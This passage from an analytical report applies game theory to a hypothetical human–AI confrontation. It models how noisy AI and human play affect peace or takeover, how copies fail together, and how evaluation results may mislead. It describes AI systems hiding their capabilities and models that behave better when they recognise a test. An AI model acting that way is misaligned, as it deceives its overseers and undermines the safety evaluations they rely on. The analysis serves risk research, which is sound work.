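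**Gains from trade.** Salib and Goldstein's contract rights are meant to make peace more valuable. In the test game, adding one point to each side's payoff from peace achieves almost nothing at λ = 1, even though it makes peace risk-dominant and an analyst assuming perfect play might therefore expect the policy to succeed. But a peaceful solution appears once λ passes about 1.03, half the precision that the original game requires. With noisy play, the policy's success therefore depends on a difference in λ too small for any current experiment to measure. If each side's payoff from peace is raised to 5, there is a solution with 92% peace even at λ = 1, though the conflict solution remains.

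**Better information about capabilities.** Suppose half of AI systems are unable to fight, and the human doesn't know which. At λ = 1, the human preempts 75% of the time, and the chance of peace is 19%. A public test that identifies the capable systems raises the chance of peace to 37% and reduces how often the AI attacks a trusting human from 6% to 0.3%. For perfect players, the test would have no benefit in the peaceful equilibrium, but in the conflict equilibrium it would save the harmless half from preemption. With noise, the test has a definite benefit, though a smaller one than it has for perfect players in the conflict equilibrium.

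This lowers the capable systems' average payoff from 0.68 to 0.32, so they have a reason to hide their abilities, as in Mohseni's model. Revealing human strength might not be straightforward either. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models cyber conflict and finds that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate. In another equilibrium, the defender gains from signalling because the signal draws more attacks.

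Under **credible restraint**, the human can't preempt at all, and perfect players always reach peace. At λ = 1 the AI still attacks by mistake 12% of the time, but restraint gives the human an average payoff of 1.81, the highest of any policy in the table. With more noise, at λ = 0.5, restraint would be a bad choice because its average payoff is 0.31, compared with 0.98 if the human keeps the option to preempt. The two policies have equal payoffs at a λ of about 0.8.

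Partial restraint has to be strong to make peace likely. If preempting lowers the human's payoff by an extra point, the chance of peace at λ = 1 is still only about 1%, but if it lowers the payoff by three extra points, the chance is 81%. Under perfect play, the game has the same two pure equilibria in both cases.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such commitments to reassure rivals who fear that it will use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could tie its hands, so that breaking a promise would bring a penalty, or adopt what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared action difficult or impossible. Tying its hands is hard because a large shift in power could make any penalty look small and because a government's intentions can change. Patell and Guest argue that reassuring rivals is easier if they are unsure whether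 the danger is real, since the United States then only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack.

This last argument applies better to the AI in the test game than to the human, who reacts to a much smaller risk.

### Patrols planned against imperfect attackers

Security agencies already use quantal response to make plans. In a security game, a defender with too few guards to protect every target all the time chooses how often to protect each one, and an attacker studies the patrols before choosing where to strike. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a choice first and the other observes that choice before acting.

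The best-known system of this kind is PROTECT, which Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California built with the US Coast Guard. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes its use in the port of Boston from April 2011. New York followed in early 2012, then Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

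The software lists the patrol routes that a boat can complete in the time available, merges equivalent ones and drops any that are worse than another. It then chooses how often to use each route. The expected payoffs from an attack on target *i*, *A*<sub>*i*</sub> for the attacker and *D*<sub>*i*</sub> for the defender, depend on the probability *c*<sub>*i*</sub> that a patrol protects it. The logit formula gives the probability *q*<sub>*i*</sub> that the attacker strikes target *i*, and the software looks for the patrols that maximise the defender's overall expected payoff, Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub>*D*<sub>*i*</sub>. The calculation is difficult because changing one patrol changes the probability of an attack on every target. The PASAQ algorithm finds an answer within a guaranteed distance of the best one.

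Only the attacker makes errors in this model, because the defender has a computer to find the best strategy, as Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) explain in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*. They also don't use level-k, because an attacker who has watched the patrols doesn't need to guess what the defender is thinking. Neither reason applies to a confrontation in which officials act under pressure and the AI can't see their decision.

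An and colleagues had no data on terrorists from which to estimate λ. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with a λ of 0.5 behaved almost randomly and one with a λ of 4 almost perfectly, so they treated this as the plausible range. They chose 1.5 because patrols planned with that value did best on average across the range. In simulations, these patrols beat ones planned for a perfect attacker throughout the range. When crews didn't follow the schedule exactly, the patrols planned with 1.5 did better at every λ tested.

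The field evidence is weaker. A Coast Guard team that played attackers judged that deterrence had improved, and crews reported more illicit activity. But PROTECT also made patrols less predictable and crews also received better guidance. Nobody compared PROTECT in the port with a system that assumed perfectly rational attackers, so the improvement may have had little to do with quantal response.

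*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, proposes a rival method, MATCH, which limits the damage from an attacker's errors instead of predicting them. If an attacker gives up 2 points by choosing an inferior target, the defender may lose at most 2 points compared with the plan's expected result. A setting called β loosens or tightens this limit.

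In 100 new games, MATCH did significantly better than planning against quantal response in 42 and significantly worse in 6. The quantal response model's predictions didn't fit people's choices in 83 of the games. Pita and colleagues then re-estimated λ for 15 games in which MATCH had done better, and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. Even when planning against quantal response used these values, MATCH still did better in 8 of the 15 games and worse in none.

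A year later, members of the same group reversed the result by changing what they assumed attackers value. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) kept the logit formula but replaced the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum of the chance of being caught, the reward and the penalty. They fitted the weights to 10 games. The new model's predictions fitted people's choices in 51% of 100 other sets of payoffs, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Plans based on the new model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 games and significantly worse in one.

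The advantage shrank when MATCH used the same information. A version with the new weights and a tuned β lost 5 games and won 3. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 27 Israeli intelligence experts, who were somewhat more precise than online workers (a λ of 0.91 against 0.77). Plans designed for perfect attackers did worse against these experts in all 22 games, so even the experts did not play perfectly.

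The improvement came from a better account of what attackers respond to, not from a better estimate of λ, and this is the most useful lesson for a forecast about AI. An analyst who fits λ carefully to the wrong payoffs may do worse than one who makes no prediction and only limits the possible damage.

### The likely opponent or the worst one

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) recommends planning for a noisy attacker as a form of insurance. The researchers simulated attacks on computer networks protected by decoys. The standard plan for a perfect attacker often makes several targets equally attractive and relies on the attacker picking the one that suits the defender best. A noisy attacker is equally likely to choose any of them, so the defender does worse on average than planned.

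Plans made for a noisy attacker did better in all 144 comparisons, even when the assumed λ was wrong. They also did better against 12 of 18 attackers that followed various decision rules, many of them not logit. They did slightly worse against attackers that nearly always picked the best target. Averaging over many values of λ gave almost the same plan as preparing for the worst of them.

In one of the main games, however, the gain was at most 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% in games with rescaled payoffs, but they call the absolute margins modest. All the attackers were formulas, not people. In one network, the attacker that did the most damage had a λ of about 0.5, so the most rational opponent isn't always the most damaging.

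A policy that is safe against any attacker can give up more than this. Suppose one guard protects two gates but can only be at one at a time. An attacker gains 2 at the first gate or 1 at the second if the gate is unguarded, and the defender loses the same amount. Guarding the first gate two thirds of the time limits the average loss to 0.67 against any attacker. Against a noisy attacker with a λ of 1, guarding it 78% of the time is slightly better, with an average loss of 0.64. But a perfect attacker would then always choose the second gate, which raises the average loss to 0.78. Planning for the noisy attacker therefore lowers the expected loss only if the defender is at least 80% sure of facing one.

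Planning for the worst is safe here because the attacker will strike whatever the defender does. In the test game, however, it can provoke the AI to fight. The worst payoff for a human who trusts is −7 and the worst for one who preempts is 1, so a cautious authority would always preempt. An AI that expects this does better by fighting.

Defences can reduce the need for such caution. Suppose the AI can see the human's decision and is either an ordinary system with a λ of 1 or one that always fights. With the original payoffs, the human should trust it only if they are at least 95% sure it is ordinary. If defences limit the harm from an attack to −1, 64% is enough.

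## Whether today's measurements hold for stronger systems and higher stakes

A forecast for the test game would use values of precision (λ) and depth measured in current systems, in games with little at stake. A real confrontation could involve a stronger AI, many copies of it, and stakes that no experiment can reproduce. The AI might also behave differently once it is no longer in an experiment. (The test-game figures and numerical examples in this section are calculations, not published results, unless a source is named.)

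### Whether capability leads to perfect play

One objection to behavioural models is that they will soon be out of date. If more capable systems make fewer errors and think further ahead, an AI will eventually play almost perfectly, and Nash equilibrium will be enough to predict it. As some evidence for this, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cites two studies in which models trained to reason gave less to a common pot than other models, as a selfish player should.

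Even an AI that played perfectly would face people who make mistakes. In the test game, a human with a λ of 1 shuts down a perfectly cooperative AI 27% of the time, so better play by the AI alone can't raise the chance of peace above 73%. A strong player also has to allow for other people's errors, since the equilibrium guess of 0 would have lost against Nagel's students. So predicting what a very capable AI will do still requires a model of the humans it is responding to.

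Real problems may also be too complex for any system to solve exactly. Saklakov cites a proof that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete when the planner can't observe everything that matters. A confrontation meets this condition because neither side can see the other's intentions. No fast general method is known for PSPACE-complete problems. Saklakov uses such results to argue that humans will struggle to verify an AI's incentives, but the results apply equally to the AI's own planning, which his model assumes is optimal. However, they concern the hardest cases, and a system could still play very well in the cases it faces.

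Greater precision (a higher λ) wouldn't necessarily make humans safer. In the test game, the AI scores 2 points less by attacking a human who trusts it than by not attacking, so it attacks less often as λ rises. But a more capable AI might also gain more from a takeover. If a takeover is worth 4 points to it instead of 1, it attacks a trusting human 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.3% of the time at λ = 5. An analyst who projects λ forward but leaves the payoffs unchanged could wrongly predict that attacks will become less frequent.

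If noise were disappearing, error rates in unfamiliar games would fall with each generation of models. Eventually, assuming that the AI best responds to people's observed behaviour would predict its choices as well as a model with a fitted λ. Results from long tasks in early 2026 didn't show this. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) studied repeated runs of the same tasks by agents from 11 frontier model families, and found that agents able to do a task sometimes failed it because random choices gradually led them away from the approach that usually worked.

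### Consistent and inconsistent failures

The most direct study of how noise changes with capability is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

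Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the wrong one with probability *e*. In the version of the measure that uses squared errors, bias² is 2*e*² and variance is 2*e*(1 − *e*), so error-incoherence is 1 − *e*. It is 90% for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and 0 for one that is always wrong.

Variance in an AI's errors is evidence about its precision, λ, while a large bias is a sign that the analyst has the payoffs or beliefs wrong. An AI with a λ of 1 that attacks a trusting human 12% of the time has an error-incoherence of 88%, and its errors are the kind that QRE describes. An AI that attacks 99.3% of the time has an error-incoherence below 1%, and no positive λ fits it unless the analyst changes the payoffs assigned to the AI.

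Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer systems have overtaken. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about the model's own attitudes to things like being shut down. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in all of these tasks. Among answers to the same science question, the longer half were also much less consistent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

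Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. Compared with smaller models, their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but equally or slightly less consistent on the hardest. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

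A rising share of variance in a model's error doesn't mean that λ is falling. Suppose a larger model's total error falls from 0.20 to 0.02 while its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%. Its variance still falls, from 0.10 to 0.018, so its choices are less noisy. The blogger RobertM makes this objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* with a more extreme example, a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as highly incoherent although it hardly ever fails. RobertM also argues that, on balance, the results on size count against the study's claim that larger models are often less coherent.

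In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent and the effect of length as their most robust finding.

Even the effect of reasoning length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the reasoning process, and a developer who limited how long a model reasons might not make it more consistent. The distinction matters less to a forecaster, because a confrontation would be a hard question too. Under either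 explanation, a λ estimated from quick answers could be too high for a decision that takes hours of reasoning.

Inconsistent errors alone are also more likely to start a conflict than to complete a takeover. If a takeover required five separate decisions to fight, and an AI independently made each one by mistake 12% of the time, it would complete the takeover in about one case in 40,000. But a single mistaken attack might be enough to make humans preempt, which would give the AI a reason to go on fighting.

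More recently, Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, found considerable consistency in models' mistakes. They sampled 20 answers per question and looked at questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers usually clustered on one option, especially in larger models and those trained to reason. This contradicts Hägele and colleagues less than it seems to, because choosing questions that a model usually gets wrong selects for bias. But it suggests a test of the logit formula. If a system in a game with several actions keeps choosing the same low-payoff action, an analyst should look for a wrong belief or an unexpected preference instead of lowering λ.

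### Thinking further when more is at stake

Standard level-k and cognitive hierarchy models give each player a fixed depth of reasoning. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) lets that depth depend on what the player stands to gain. Let *c*(*k*) be the mental effort the *k*th step of reasoning takes and *v*(*k*) its value, which is larger when payoffs vary more. The player keeps going until the next step would take more effort than it is worth. Players look only one step ahead, because they can't know the value of ideas they haven't had yet. The effort needed can fall suddenly once a player sees the pattern, and that player may then follow the reasoning to its end.

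In this model, players may act at a lower level than they are capable of. A player who could take five steps of reasoning but believes the opponent will stop after one does best to play at level 2. In general, a player whose own limit is *k̂* and who believes the opponent's limit is *m* plays at the lower of *k̂* and *m* + 1. Expecting an opponent to reason further can therefore make a player act at a higher level, but only up to their own limit.

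Alaoui and Penta tested this on 120 students in Barcelona, using a version of the 11–20 game. Each player picks a number from 11 to 20. A player whose number is exactly one below the other's gets a bonus, and if both pick the same number, each gets 10 extra tokens. Each step of reasoning lowers the choice by one, starting from 20. The bonus was either 20 tokens (€1) or 80 tokens (€4). The researchers grouped the students by field of study or by their score on a logic test, and told them which group their opponent came from.

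| Average number chosen | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science students and high scorers, against their own group | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Science students and high scorers, against the other group | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Humanities students and low scorers, against their own group | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Humanities students and low scorers, against the other group | 16.8 | 15.6 |

The larger bonus lowered the numbers in every comparison. The science students and high scorers also chose slightly higher numbers against the other group, as if they expected less of it, but this difference was only weakly significant. The other students chose similar numbers against both groups.

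The change in bonus could also have lowered the students' numbers without making anyone think harder. Suppose a student expects 30% of opponents to choose 20, 35% to choose 19, 20% to choose 18 and 15% to choose 17. With these beliefs, the student's best choice is 19 under the smaller bonus and 18 under the larger one. The averages of 15.6 are also close to the 15.5 that random choice would give, but the most common choices in that group were 18 and 17, so the students weren't simply guessing.

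If depth of reasoning does rise with the stakes, a low-stakes experiment could be badly misleading, as the test game shows. Suppose level-0 players choose at random and officials in a drill think one step ahead. The officials preempt, and an AI that knows this fights. In a real crisis, the officials might think two steps ahead and trust the AI. The AI cooperates if it realises this, but attacks people who trust it if it still expects them to think as they did in the drill. Higher stakes would matter much less if both sides began by assuming peace, because players at every level would then keep the peace.

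Experiments that give an AI more time to reason don't quite show how it would respond to higher stakes, because an operator's settings may limit its reasoning whatever the stakes. The available evidence comes from questions with right answers. In Hägele and colleagues' experiments, raising the reasoning limit made models more accurate and made the errors of all but Sonnet 4 slightly more consistent. But models often use the extra time to elaborate on their first idea. When Shen and Yao had Qwen3-8B answer immediately and then again after full reasoning, it repeated 62% of its wrong first answers on a set of story-based puzzles and 26% on a broader set of exam questions.

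The test already suggested for λ, multiplying the payoffs of a new game, could also show whether stakes affect depth of reasoning. Researchers would need to record how long the model reasons and which level its choice matches. If the level changes when only the size of the payoffs changes, a τ measured at low stakes won't carry over to a confrontation.

### Copies that fail together

A company may run thousands of copies of one AI system, which makes QRE's assumption of independent errors a serious weakness. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave small open models questions about common misconceptions. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for two different models. They estimate the number of independent forecasters that *N* copies are worth as

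*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation. At 0.68, ten copies are worth only 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more hardly helps.

This correlation is closely related to the bias that Hägele and colleagues measure. Copies can fail together without communicating because each is likely to get the same questions wrong. For questions with two answers, error-incoherence equals (1 − *ρ*) multiplied by the share of correct answers. Begin and colleagues' Llama model had a correlation of 0.59 and was right 70% of the time, so about 29% of its error was inconsistent. Questions about misconceptions probably make this correlation unusually high.

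To see how correlation affects the risk of a large failure, suppose ten copies of an AI each attack a trusting human 12% of the time, the rate at λ = 1. A simple way to add correlation is to assume that all ten make the same choice with probability *ρ* and choose independently otherwise.

| Chance that | Independent | *ρ* = 0.4 | *ρ* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one attacks | 72% | 48% | 30% |
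| At least five attack | 0.4% | 5% | 8.5% |
| All ten attack | about 1 in 1.7 billion | 4.8% | 8.3% |

Correlation between copies makes it less likely that at least one attacks but far more likely that they all do. It also removes the warning that small incidents would otherwise give. The numbers depend on how the copies are linked. With the same correlation of 0.7, a smoother model in which the chance of an attack varies from one situation to another gives a 4.6% chance that all ten copies attack, instead of 8.3%. Nobody has measured the correlation for a decision to attack.

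Correlation between runs also makes it less effective to require several of them to agree before an action is allowed. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias didn't change. They note that averaging is impractical when actions are irreversible, but an operator could ask for several answers before allowing such an action. If an attack went ahead only when at least three of five independent runs chose it, the 12% risk would fall to 1.4%, as if λ had risen from 1 to 2.1. With a correlation of 0.68 between runs, the risk would fall only to 8.6%.

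Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models agree with each other more than with the truth, especially if they are large or come from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is.

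*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

The problem may grow with capability. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models trade in 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's behaviour that moved prices towards an asset's true value. The remaining behaviour was more similar among the more capable models, and averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of its variance. The result rests on 21 pairs drawn from seven models, so it is weaker evidence than 21 independent observations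 would be.

Ross and colleagues also gave every trader the same misleading commentary. Prices then moved further from the true value when more of the traders were language models, and the average error reached up to five to seven times the baseline. In the test game, a false report that humans were about to preempt could make every copy fight at the same time. A high λ would not protect against this, because each copy would be responding correctly to what it believed.

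Errors can also be correlated over time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) hypothesizes that "a confused agent tends to stay confused". If so, the total risk over many steps would be lower than if errors were independent, but an attack that did begin would be more likely to continue.

Researchers can detect shared errors by running many copies of a system through a varied set of situations and counting how many fight in each. If the errors were independent, the counts would be close to the average. Begin and colleagues found that the copies were all correct or all wrong more often than independent errors would explain.

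### Systems that recognise a test

All these measurements rely on an AI playing in a test as it would elsewhere. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that recent models sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated, and that this can change their behaviour. A model might behave better because it is being watched, or attack more readily because it treats the conflict as fictional.

If an AI attacks less often when it recognises a test, test results can make it look safe when it isn't. Suppose an AI has a λ of 2.5 when it recognises a test and 1 when it doesn't, and it recognises 90% of tests. Facing a human who trusts it, it attacks in 0.67% of the tests it recognises and 12% of those it doesn't, or 1.8% overall. From that overall rate, an analyst would estimate its λ at 2.0. A human who makes no errors can trust an AI with a λ above about 1.04, so the analyst would conclude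 that this AI can be trusted. But outside tests its λ is 1, and the human would do better to preempt. More tests of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

Searching a model's written reasoning, as Cobben and colleagues did, finds only the cases in which the model writes that it has recognised a test. A better check is to vary how realistic the same decision looks while keeping the payoffs fixed. Evaluators can also rebuild decisions that the system has already faced in ordinary use and compare the two sets of choices. If the system fights more often as the signs of a test disappear, the λ from the original tests is too high.

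Neither check can fully reproduce the situation that matters most, in which a takeover would really succeed and humans couldn't reverse it. An AI that behaved well only because it expected people to correct it afterwards would pass both. The human data have a similar weakness, since the students in these experiments knew they could lose a few euros at most.
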